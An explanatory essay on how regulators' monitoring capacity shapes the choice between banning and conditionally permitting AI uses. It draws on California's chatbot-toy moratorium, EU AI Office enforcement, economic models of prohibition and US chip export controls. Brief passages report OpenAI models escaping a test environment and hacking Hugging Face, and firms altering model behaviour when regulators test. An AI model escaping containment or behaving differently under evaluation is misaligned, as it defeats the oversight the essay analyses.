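# Monitoring capacity and the choice between permitting and banning AI uses

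## What it means to monitor an AI use

Monitoring capacity is a regulator's ability to find out whether people and companies are following a rule. It depends on staff, legal access, data and technical tools. It matters for AI because many uses are harmless most of the time but occasionally dangerous, and outsiders often cannot tell when. A government in that position can ban the use entirely, allow it under conditions the government cannot enforce, or pay for the means to check.

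California faced this choice in 2026 over talking toys. Manufacturers had begun putting companion chatbots, AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and sustain a relationship with the user, into teddy bears, robots and dolls, and advertised some of them to children as young as three. Inspectors cannot listen to every conversation a child has with such a toy. Most of what the toys say is presumably innocuous, but Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill on the subject, pointed to some that had given children explicit sexual advice and tips on finding knives and matches at home. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 867* (2026), reproduces his statement.

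The governor signed the bill on 10 September. It bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031, and defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban covers harmless chatbot toys as well as harmful ones.

### The options and what each requires a regulator to see

The toy law is a blanket ban, which prohibits a whole use, product or class of user, including harmless instances. It is also a moratorium because it has an end date. California had other options, and each would have required the state to observe something different.

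| Option | What it allows | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing in the prohibited class | Whether a product or use belongs to the class |
| Moratorium | Nothing until a set date | The same, and later whether the reasons for the pause still hold |
| Licence | Use by approved holders | Whether an applicant meets the standard, and whether anyone operates without approval |
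| Conditional permission | Use that meets stated conditions, such as testing, reporting or human review | Whether the conditions hold, for as long as the use goes on |
| Unregulated use | Everything | Nothing in advance; harm surfaces through complaints, injuries and lawsuits |

Enforcing a ban requires the least observation, but it still requires some. An inspector in a toy shop has to establish only that a toy bear contains a companion chatbot, not what the chatbot has said to anyone. However, the statute exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. If a manufacturer argues that its bear qualifies for this exemption, someone has to study how the bear behaves.

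For chatbots on phones and computers, California had already chosen conditional permission, which allows a use only while stated conditions are met. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires companies to keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027 they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, leaving out any personal information. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The state will therefore see a published protocol and an annual report, but it may learn whether the protocol worked in a particular conversation only when a family goes to court. Some of the duties also depend on what a company knows about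 a user's age, which outsiders cannot directly observe.

A rule called a prohibition can still be conditional. The EU's new prohibition on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* dates to 2 December 2026, is an example. According to a summary from the European Parliament, suppliers may not market such systems unless they have adequate technical safeguards, so someone has to judge what counts as adequate.

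### Two claims about weak monitoring

Discussions of laws like these often conflate a descriptive claim with a normative one. The descriptive claim is that weak monitoring causes blanket bans, because regulators prohibit a use when they cannot check the conditions under which they would otherwise have allowed it. The normative claim is that regulators should permit only what they can verify. Cases can refute the descriptive claim, but they can only inform the normative one, which also depends on how many harmless uses a society should give up to prevent harmful ones.

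The toy law gives the descriptive claim rather weak support. Senator Steve Padilla's stated reasons were the harms that researchers had found and the need for time to write safety standards, which he called "in their infancy", and his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* gives the same account. Lacking a standard is a different problem from being unable to check compliance with one. California had also left chatbot apps legal for teenagers a year earlier, under conditions it can barely observe. Conversations with an app are no easier to monitor than conversations with a toy, so if weak monitoring were enough to produce a ban, California would have banned both.

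Other explanations seem at least as good. The toys were for younger children, and few groups defended them. The committee listed only a civil-justice lobby and the state's retailers as opponents, and the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1. Ease of enforcement may have influenced legislators somewhat, though they didn't say so. To give it more weight, one would want evidence that they considered a conditional rule and dropped it because nobody could check compliance.

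The normative claim nearly became law in California in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from everyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the systems would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Briefly news report *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. It is hard to see how any company could have ensured this when a chatbot composes a fresh answer to every message, so the condition would probably have worked as a ban. Newsom instead signed the more permissive SB 243, as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported.

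The normative claim, "permit only what you can verify", has some merit. A condition that nobody can check favours companies that quietly ignore it over those that pay to comply, and it gives parents an unfounded assurance. But the claim has two weaknesses. First, checking comes in degrees, and a regulator who insisted on certainty would permit almost nothing. Second, a ban also needs checking, so where people can continue a prohibited use unseen, the claim gives no reason to expect a ban to work better than a condition.

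Governments can also build the monitoring capacity they lack. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about the rules for the most advanced models. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

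### Verification and assessment

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or whether someone is complying with a specific rule. Assessment means judging what a system can do and how dangerous it is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the technical tools that regulators lack, treats the two as separate capacities. It also lists a third, access, which is the ability to interact with a system and obtain data about it.

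Suppose a toy maker states that its bear runs a filter against sexual topics, and that the filter in the bears it sells is the one a laboratory tested. An inspector with the right access can verify both statements. Judging whether the bear is a suitable companion for a four-year-old requires assessment, which inspecting the filter cannot replace. A regulator can therefore succeed at verification and still know little about safety if the test it required was poor. This is a real concern, since Reuel and colleagues described the assessment of large general-purpose models as "more an art than a science".

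The distinction also determines how strict the normative claim is. A rule that permits only uses whose conditions a regulator can check is demanding but possible. It is much harder to permit only uses that a regulator can show to be safe, and people who defend the first rule sometimes shift to defending the second.

### Why AI is hard to monitor

A single model can have many uses, from drafting office emails to talking to toddlers through a toy. When the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, examined four chatbot toys in 2025, three of them relied on some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not permit children under 13 to use. To monitor such a use, a regulator has to examine both the model and the toy, because examining the model alone would not reveal the toy, and the toy is a thin layer over a system that another company controls.

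A trained model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can easily copy, so models are harder for inspectors to count or trace than cars or shipments of chips. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run it outside the developer's view.

Behaviour also shifts, partly because developers keep changing their systems. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that by the time human assessors finish checking a system, it has probably changed. They say a useful check needs current information, with some proof of its accuracy when the supplier is not trustworthy. They predict that only software can keep up with the job, a claim they present as provocative. The difficulty behind it is real, because a certificate describes only the version that somebody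 tested.

A chatbot's behaviour changes with context, even when the software stays the same. The California committee's analysis describes an experiment in which researchers gave a chatbot the case of a taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine. The chatbot urged him to take a small dose to get through the week. The committee argued that a chatbot that has information about a user's habits may reinforce them. If so, an inspector who opens a new conversation and asks a few difficult questions could miss the conversations that matter most.

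### What monitoring capacity consists of

The European Commission's AI Office illustrates the parts of monitoring capacity in one institution. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models, under powers that took effect on 2 August 2026.

Critics mention staffing more than any other part of monitoring. Politis reported that the two units for compliance and for the safety of advanced models employed 71 people as enforcement began, with about 40 more posts due in 2027. Roughly 40 of the 71 work in the safety unit. The Commission put that unit's staff at "over 40", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while Stan (2026) counted 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according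 to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The office's strength is its legal access. It can demand documents, evaluate models directly and request access that extends to source code, as Christoph explains. Officials may also interview company staff during investigations, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. However, in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether it could be enforced in this case, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays from the New York Times. More inspectors would not have resolved that legal uncertainty.

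Most monitoring data comes from the companies. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office asked the two companies about the summer's hacking incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office also gets some information that companies did not select, through separate channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

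Regulators use technical tools to turn access into findings. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, points out that a company could watch for the Commission's tests and change its model's behaviour while they run. A regulator therefore needs ways to test without being detected. Uuk notes that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

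Penalties determine whether detecting a violation matters. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Economists weigh such penalties together with the detection rate, the share of violations that monitoring finds.

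### Audits, compute reporting and logs

Three tools recur in proposals for monitoring AI.

A third-party audit is an examination of a system or company by a body independent of both the company and the regulator. Auditors can read internal documents, compare a company's promises with its practice and run their own tests. They see only what the company lets them see during the audit, and they cannot vouch for later versions of the system. Auditors who can query a model but not look inside it also depend on testing methods that Reuel and colleagues list among unsolved problems.

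Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs, chip clusters or cloud customers. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Governments can use the reports to learn who is building the largest models before they are released, and cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data about their customers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a set size. The reports contain little information about what a model is for and none about how people later use it. Customers can also disguise a large job by splitting it across accounts or providers.

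Model-side logging means that whoever runs a model keeps records of its inputs, outputs and actions. It is the only one of the three tools that records individual conversations. With a toy maker's logs, an investigator could read what the bear told a particular child, but storing children's private conversations is itself a hazard. Logs do not show what a user did after the conversation ended, and the company under investigation is usually the one that keeps them. Someone who runs a copied model on a private machine can do so without keeping logs.

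## When a ban is easier to enforce than a rule

Audits, compute reports and logs cost money, and someone has to review them. A government that bans a use outright may not need them. Economists analyzed this idea for liquor, pollution and drugs in the 2000s, and they disagree about how broadly it applies.

### Why a crude limit can beat a tax

Economists generally prefer taxes to prohibitions for reducing harm. A tax equal to the harm lets people continue an activity if they value it more than the tax, whereas a prohibition stops everyone. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, defended this preference even when the state is unsure how much harm an activity does. Yet governments often limit quantities instead. They close liquor shops on Sundays rather than tax Sunday sales, and they set hunting seasons rather than tax each animal killed.

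*A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that governments often restrict an activity instead of taxing it because it costs less to catch offenders. Under a tax on Sunday liquor sales, a shopkeeper can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the accounts to find out. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbours who couldn't audit the shop can also report it for opening on a Sunday.

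In the model, an enforcer gains A from convicting a violator. The enforcer might be an official hoping for promotion, or a competitor or neighbour with a grievance. Proving a violation in court costs c, whether the law is a ban or a tax. A breach of the ban costs nothing to find, but an unpaid tax costs a further K to find. Every firm in the industry does the same harm, t, which is also the amount of the tax. Some firms earn more than t from operating and others earn less, so ideally only those earning more than t would operate. If all of them operate, total harm exceeds total earnings, so closing the whole industry would be an improvement.

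| Enforcer's gain, A | Result of a tax | Result of a ban | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than c + K | Only the high earners operate | The industry closes | Tax |
| Between c and c + K | Nobody checks, and every firm operates | The industry closes | Ban |
| Less than c | Nobody checks, and every firm operates | Nobody prosecutes, and every firm operates | Neither works |

Suppose the gain from enforcement is 5, proof costs 2 and searching costs 4. Prosecuting a firm for breaking a ban is worthwhile because it requires only proof, which costs less than the gain. Looking for unpaid tax is not worthwhile, because search and proof together cost 6. A ban then closes the good firms along with the bad ones, but this is still better than letting them all operate untaxed.

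When the tax is enforceable, enforcers would have no reason to inspect if every firm paid, but without inspections no firm would pay. The two sides settle at an inspection probability of t/Z, where t is the tax and Z is the fine, because a firm is then indifferent between paying the tax and risking the fine. With a tax of 2 and a fine of 20, enforcers inspect one firm in ten. Low earners leave the industry because they would lose money whether they paid or cheated. A large fine can replace a good deal of monitoring if firms are able to pay it.

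In the bottom row of the table, even a breach of the ban costs too much to prosecute, so the government may as well leave the industry alone. Bans therefore suit a regulator that can enforce a simple prohibition but not a more complicated rule. The argument does not imply that the weakest regulators will ban the most.

Glaeser and Shleifer accept that rewarding enforcers better sometimes helps, but they warn that bigger rewards tempt enforcers to bring false cases. They also admit that simple limits invite evasion. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms.

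### From taxes to conditions

Glaeser and Shleifer compared bans with taxes. They did not consider permission that depends on testing, reporting or human review, so applying their result to conditional permission is an inference.

The inference is partly reasonable because a broken condition, like an unpaid tax, does not change how the product looks. A toy bear whose maker tested its filter looks the same on the shelf as one whose maker did not, and K is the cost of telling them apart. The point about private enforcement also applies. A parent or a rival manufacturer can report a chatbot toy on sale in a state that bans such toys, but neither is likely to know whether the maker skipped a test.

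The analogy is weaker in other respects. A tax changes which firms carry on an activity but not how much harm each one does, whereas a condition can make the activity safer, so even patchy compliance may be worth something. More importantly, the assumption that breaches of a ban cost nothing to find is plausible for an open shop and roughly right for a toy on a shelf, but wrong for an employee who drafts letters with a forbidden chatbot at home or someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Their breaches may be as hard to find as breaches of a condition, which would remove the enforcement argument for a ban.

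The choice should depend on how much easier the ban is to check than the condition. Weak monitoring should lead to bans where inspectors can see the use but not whether anyone is meeting the conditions. This may make California's choices look more consistent than they did at first, because a state can find chatbot toys in shops but cannot see a teenager open an app. The pattern could easily be a coincidence, since legislators gave other reasons and could have policed the companies behind the apps.

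### The cost of driving a market underground

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, replied directly to Glaeser and Shleifer, objecting that the earlier model largely ignored how enforcement reduces supply. Their main example was illegal drugs, where breaches of the ban are expensive to find. Governments spend heavily on police, courts and prisons, as do suppliers on hiding from them.

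A ban on supply reduces consumption mainly by raising suppliers' costs, which raises the price. How much people cut back depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for each one percent change in price. Estimates for drugs cluster around −0.5, so if enforcement raises the price by 10 percent, consumption falls by about 5 percent and total spending on drugs rises by about 5 percent. In a competitive market, suppliers' costs equal total spending, so the trade uses more resources even though people consume less.

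A tax can raise the price just as much without this waste. Suppose a drug costs 10 to produce legally and enforcing a ban pushes its price up to 30. The government could legalise the drug, tax it at slightly under 20, and keep the same penalties for anyone who sells it untaxed. Legal sellers would then charge slightly less than 30 and undercut the underground sellers, who still face costs of 30. With almost nobody left underground, the government would have few people to catch and punish. It could reduce consumption further by raising the tax and the penalties together. Becker and colleagues concluded that a tax on a legal good could cut output by more than the best enforcement of a ban.

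Their result holds only if the government can set any punishment it likes for underground sellers and legalisation does not increase demand by much. They acknowledged that the evidence on demand was unclear.

Both papers are theoretical, and they differ on whether a legal market makes illegal sellers harder to catch, a question inspectors could answer better than economists. Becker and colleagues assume that a given enforcement effort hurts underground sellers just as much when a legal trade exists alongside them. Glaeser and Shleifer assume the opposite, because untaxed bottles look like taxed ones.

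If the reply also applies to AI, lawful providers might drive out unlawful ones when complying with the conditions costs less than hiding. This seems likely for diagnostic software, since hospitals want a supplier they can name to their insurers. But unlawful providers would probably survive where a condition removes the feature customers want.

### Do weaker states ban more?

Governments with little ability to enforce bans adopt many of them, which is odd if bans are so expensive to enforce. Desierto and Nye (2010), in *Why Do Weak States Prefer Prohibition to Taxation?*, proposed that corruption explains this. Becker and colleagues had treated what suppliers spend to evade a ban, including bribes, as waste. Desierto and Nye counted the bribes as income for the officials who receive them. A dealer pays only if the threat of arrest is real, so corrupt officials have a reason to maintain that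 threat, which keeps supply low.

Taxation gives them no such reason. Legal producers do not need officials to keep quiet and have little reason to help them steal. Desierto and Nye later added, in *Prohibition versus Taxation in Corrupt Environments*, that a corrupt government living off stolen tax revenue would want the market to be large.

This mechanism is different from a lack of monitoring capacity, because an official who collects a bribe from a dealer knows who the dealer is. If anything, the theory requires officials to monitor the trade closely and then misuse what they learn.

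Desierto and Nye also compared 101 countries using Transparency International's 2009 index of perceived corruption, where a higher score means less corruption. The 66 countries that banned prostitution averaged 3.53, compared with 4.96 for the 35 that allowed and taxed it. The 33 countries that banned gambling averaged 3.31, and the other 68 averaged 4.26. The comparison for drugs is useless because only one country, the Netherlands, counted as permitting them. These are simple averages, not adjusted for income or religion, and Desierto and Nye classified national laws partly from Wikipedia, travel guides and casino directories. Perceived corruption is also a poor measure of monitoring capacity.

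E-cigarettes offer a better test, because they are fairly new and some advocates of bans make the monitoring argument openly. In *Where Bans Are Best* (2020), The Union, an international lung-health organisation, urged low- and middle-income countries to ban e-cigarette sales. It argued that many of these countries already struggled to enforce smoke-free rules and age limits. Regulating e-cigarettes would also require product standards, laboratory tests, registration and shop inspections, and The Union doubted that they could manage these without taking resources from existing tobacco control. But only about three of its ten arguments concerned capacity. Others dealt with teenage addiction, lobbying by the tobacco industry and weak evidence that e-cigarettes help smokers quit, so a health ministry could have followed the advice for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

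Governments' responses to e-cigarettes fit the three-row table better than they fit the simple claim that weak states ban. Egbe, Nyatsanza and Fagbule (2025), in *Global disparities in the regulation of electronic cigarettes*, checked 194 countries and found that 54 of 60 high-income countries had some e-cigarette regulation or ban, compared with only 6 of 26 low-income countries. Most low-income countries had neither.

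Egbe and colleagues counted rules and bans together, so their figures cannot show which a weak state chooses when it does act. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *E-Cigarettes* (2026) helps a little because it lists the two separately, with at least 47 jurisdictions that ban e-cigarette sales and 109 that permit and regulate them, mostly as of July 2025. Many capable states ban sales, including Norway, Singapore and Qatar. Of the countries that the World Bank has recently classed as low-income, Ethiopia, the Gambia, North Korea, Syria and Uganda ban sales, while Sierra Leone and Togo regulate them. Seven countries are too few to settle much, but the majority for bans is what Glaeser and Shleifer would expect.

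Research on other products points to different causes. Horban compared the legal status of cryptocurrencies in 172 economies and found that democracy, but not corruption, predicted governments' responses. Behuria (2019) suggested that the power of plastic manufacturers may partly explain why Rwanda carried out its ban on plastic bags while similar efforts in Kenya and Uganda faltered. The review *Regulation of illegal drugs* attributes continued prohibition more to a lack of political will than of technical means, though it finds that institutional capacity varies.

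None of this research measures how well regulators detect violations and then tests whether poor detection leads to bans. The cross-country evidence for the descriptive claim is thin.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how the choice depends on detection. Of 100 deployments of an AI system, 80 are harmless and each add 1 unit of value, while 20 are harmful and each subtract 6. Monitoring costs 10 units and stops a share d of the harmful deployments without affecting the harmless ones. This share equals the detection rate if regulators stop every violation they find and nobody is deterred.

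Conditional permission is then worth 80 − 120(1 − d) − 10, which simplifies to 120d − 50.

| Policy | Value of harmless uses | Harm that gets through | Cost of monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 80 | 120 | 0 | −40 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban that stops all harmless uses but half the harmful ones | 0 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Conditional permission, d = 0.25 | 80 | 90 | 10 | −20 |
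| Conditional permission, d = 0.75 | 80 | 30 | 10 | +40 |

Conditional permission does better than a perfectly obeyed ban if d, the share of harmful uses that the regulator detects, is above about 0.42. If d is below about 0.08, monitoring wastes money, and the government would do better not to regulate at all.

The result changes when some users evade the ban. If law-abiding users give up all 80 harmless deployments while half of the harmful ones continue in secret, the ban yields −60. Conditional permission yields −50 even if its monitoring catches nothing, so it is better than this ban at any value of d, and doing nothing is also better than this ban.

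More generally, if a ban stops a share s of the harmful uses, conditional permission is better whenever d is greater than s − 0.58. The 0.58 is the value of the harmless uses minus the cost of monitoring (70), divided by the total potential harm (120). The ban is better only if it stops at least 58 percentage points more of the harm than monitoring would.

That margin depends heavily on how bad the harmful uses are. If each did 100 units of harm instead of 6, the margin would shrink to 3.5 percentage points, and a regulator would need to stop 96.5 percent of them to match a perfectly obeyed ban. People who agree about how many harmful uses a regulator can stop can therefore disagree about whether to ban, because some expect catastrophic misuse and others expect ordinary accidents.

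The ban looks better in this example than it would in practice because it is free to enforce. Monitoring does too, because real inspectors sometimes stop harmless uses by mistake. If they wrongly blocked a tenth of harmless uses, the threshold for monitoring to beat a perfect ban would rise from 0.42 to about 0.48.

### Permitting only what a regulator can verify

In the example, even mediocre monitoring is enough to justify permitting the use. People who want to permit only uses that regulators can verify could object that nobody knows d in advance and that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

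They can also point to what happens when governments impose conditions they cannot enforce. ESID, a research programme on the politics of development, found that in countries with low state capability, when stricter regulation adds 100 days to the legal waiting time for a construction permit, the predicted share of firms that get one within 15 days rises. These firms have most likely made a private arrangement with an official, and the main effect of the stricter rule is to make such arrangements more valuable.

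The argument for a ban is stronger before a market is established. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in a companion guide also titled *E-Cigarettes* (2026), advises governments with little enforcement capacity to consider banning sales at least until they have the infrastructure to regulate. It warns that a ban may no longer be feasible once a market is established, and recommends strict regulation in that case. By this reasoning, a government that allows a new AI product and promises to build monitoring later may lose the option of a ban. The market for chatbot toys was still at a stage when a ban was feasible, but the market for chatbots on phones probably was not.

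*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) developed the most explicit version of this position for AI. It proposed that high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring or policing, should be unlawful until their providers prove otherwise. An earlier paper by the pair, *From Transparency to Justification*, called this a "presumption of unlawfulness". Before selling a system, a provider would have to show a public authority that it met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The authority would base its decision on a written justification, and the public could see at least a summary.

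Malgieri and Pasquale argued for shifting the burden of proof to companies, mostly because regulators struggle to monitor them. Regulators have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and after an opaque system harms someone, they often cannot work out what it did. Shifting the burden makes the company pay for the evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale also argued that late intervention hurts users. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT after many people had come to rely on them, and some users were distressed to lose them. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the decisions were justified, but that a check before release would have avoided the dilemma of whether to block products people already relied on.

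The proposal requires assessment as well as verification, because whether a system is appropriate cannot be determined from a test score. A strict reading of the five requirements would keep many useful systems off the market because nobody knows how to prove that these systems meet them.

A licensing regime also has to detect people who operate without a licence, because it bans the activity for anyone who doesn't have one. Many people get around bans on other products. *Estimation of the global number of e-cigarette users in 2020* puts the number of people vaping worldwide in 2018 at 58.1 million, including 9.5 million in countries that banned e-cigarette sales. Some American police forces found ways around bans on facial recognition even though their own governments had imposed them.

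Malgieri and Pasquale conceded that their standard "may not seem administrable now" and suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, such as systems that affect more than a million people. A product with a million users is hard to hide, so licensing is workable for large commercial services. But this approach leaves out small operators and private copies of open-weight models. A rule of "permit only what you can verify" would imply banning these, and nobody could verify compliance with that ban either.

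A ban can also prevent regulators from learning about the activity they banned. According to Blockworks, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that a blanket ban on cryptocurrency might be unenforceable and that policymakers would "lose all sight of these markets". Regulators can require lawful companies to keep logs and report accidents, but people who use a banned product have good reason to do neither.

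Licensing can produce knowledge through testing before release, but some problems appear only when ordinary people use a system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who consulted them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, partly because they gave the models incomplete information. A regulator that tested only the models would have missed this. Limited permission, with few users and close observation, seems a better way to find such problems than either a ban or a general release.

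Bans teach governments something about enforcement. *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2011) studies how Americans changed their minds about alcohol prohibition as they learned what it cost to enforce. The country reversed the policy after 14 years. This was a slow way to learn, and it revealed more about the ban than about how well permitting alcohol under conditions would have worked.

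Mukundan and colleagues also argue that what a regulator can measure may not be what matters. They cite a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 improved performance on mathematics practice. When the researchers took the tool away, those students did worse than classmates who had never had it. If a regulator had permitted AI tutors on condition that practice scores rose, it could have verified full compliance while the students learned less. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm, so the problem lay in the measure as well as the tool.

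Bans have the same weakness. CAPRI's *The Bag Ban Theory*, a study of plastic policies in three Caribbean countries, found that bans had reduced the most visible plastic waste but that the evidence on their wider effects on health and the environment was inconclusive.

Mukundan and colleagues propose permitting a system only for the purposes that the evidence supports. There is a good case for permitting software to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, because doctors understand how the disease shows up in the eye and have checked the results against specialists' judgements. Using the same software to decide on treatment would need further evidence. This approach keeps part of the verification principle but drops the assumption that passing a test proves a product is safe. It also gives the regulator the new task of checking that clinics stay within the approved purpose.

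A government that wants to ban a use can also abuse the rule by refusing to fund inspectors and then citing the lack of inspectors as its reason. Underfunding may happen even without that intent. Ronconi, writing about labour law, attributes weak enforcement partly to the short time horizons of those in power, because the benefits of inspection take years to appear. Under unlawfulness by default, the same neglect would leave applications unread, which for the applicants amounts to a ban.

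Malgieri and Pasquale suggested that licence fees could pay for the staff. Fees would make the regulator less dependent on the annual budget, though more dependent on the companies it licenses. A legislature could also name in the ban the test or inspectors the regulator lacks, and let the ban lapse if the government has not paid for them by a set date. That would discourage officials who want the ban to last from withholding the money, but it would give officials who want the product on sale a reason to withhold it.

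## US exports of AI chips to China

The United States has changed its policy on selling advanced chips to China twice, which makes these exports a good test of the claim that weak monitoring causes blanket bans. It first barred sales to particular military buyers, then to nearly everyone in China, and in 2026 it allowed some sales again under conditions. If the claim is right, officials should have imposed the ban when they could not see how Chinese buyers used the chips, and relaxed it when they could. The ban fits this prediction fairly well, but the relaxation does not.

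Officials needed to know the end use, meaning what a buyer does with a product after the sale. The same chip can train a shopping app's recommendation system or run military simulations, and officials cannot tell which by inspecting it at the port.

### Blocking named buyers

In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Commercial customers in China could still buy them. According to Gregory Allen's 2022 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, direct sales to the military ended, but shell companies bought the chips and passed them on. The university then used the banned Xeons to build new supercomputers that ranked among the best in the world.

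To enforce a rule of this kind, an inspector has to know who the real buyer is in each purchase. A shell company is cheap to set up and looks on paper like any other small distributor, so unlawful buyers could hide among lawful ones. Allen's evidence, the finished machines, proves that the block failed, but not how many chips got through or whether more inspectors could have stopped them.

### The October 2022 thresholds

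On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to regulate by type of chip as well as by buyer. Exporters now needed a licence to send anyone in China a chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips wired together, so the bureau meant the data-rate threshold to cover chips built for data centres but not those built for single machines such as game consoles.

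How many operations a chip can perform per second depends on how precise the numbers are. The Bureau therefore multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of each number in bits and calls the result total processing performance. At 16 bits, 300 trillion operations per second gives a score of 4,800. The later rules use the same measure.

The rule was formally a licensing system, but Allen reports that policymakers told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. He called the rule a ban in all but name. It covered Chinese technology companies, the Chinese military and even American companies running data centres in China.

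Allen's argument for such a broad rule starts from China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces. If the policy works, a sale to a Chinese technology company may also be a sale to the military. Attempts to separate the two, such as the Intel block, had achieved little. Allen therefore called ending all sales "the only realistic way" to prevent military end use. He was paraphrasing the administration's thinking, and no official is on record as having used the phrase.

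The argument involves two problems, and monitoring would not solve the second. American officials could not tell which civilian buyers were supplying the military, and better inspection might have helped with that. But if Chinese companies share their technology with the military as a matter of policy, even complete inspection would detect the transfers without preventing them.

China's limits on inspections are separate evidence that the monitoring problem was real. American officials can inspect a buyer in China only if the Chinese commerce ministry agrees, and it allowed almost no inspections in the roughly two years before October 2022. On the day it issued the chip rule, the Bureau announced that it would put companies on a warning list if their government delayed an inspection for 60 days, and could cut them off from most American technology after another 60. China began to allow inspections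 again within months. The threat of a ban had led to some monitoring, an effect the economic models of the 2000s leave out.

Even so, weak monitoring explains only part of the 2022 decision. The same package cut China off from American chip-design software, chipmaking machines and the components for building such machines. These measures were meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips, which inspecting end use could not have done. Allen described the policy towards large parts of the Chinese technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill". American data centres in China lost access too, although they should have been the easiest to inspect, which also suggests that monitoring was not the only concern. Officials gave up on rules for particular buyers because the Intel block had failed, but much of the rest of the decision came from a wish to hold back Chinese AI.

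Performance thresholds are easy to check but also easy to design around. Nvidia, which dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with its data exchange slowed to below 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to export until a year later, when the Bureau ended the exemption for chips below that speed.

### Inspectors and smugglers

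After the 2022 rule, the United States' difficulty inspecting chips shifted largely to countries other than China. A seller could lawfully ship a server to Malaysia or Singapore, and someone there could send it on to China.

The Bureau had few people to look for this. In the early 2020s it posted about a dozen export control officers abroad, each responsible for a large region, and completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year. In a typical check, an official visits the buyer, confirms that the goods are there and asks what they are for. The checks covered all kinds of controlled products, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some involved AI chips.

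Criminal cases give an idea of how much got past the export controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had relabelled chips with the name of a made-up brand. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a much larger alleged scheme, involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants diverted many of the servers to China and set up dummy machines to mislead auditors. If that is true, inspectors would not have detected the diversion just by visiting the warehouse and counting the servers.

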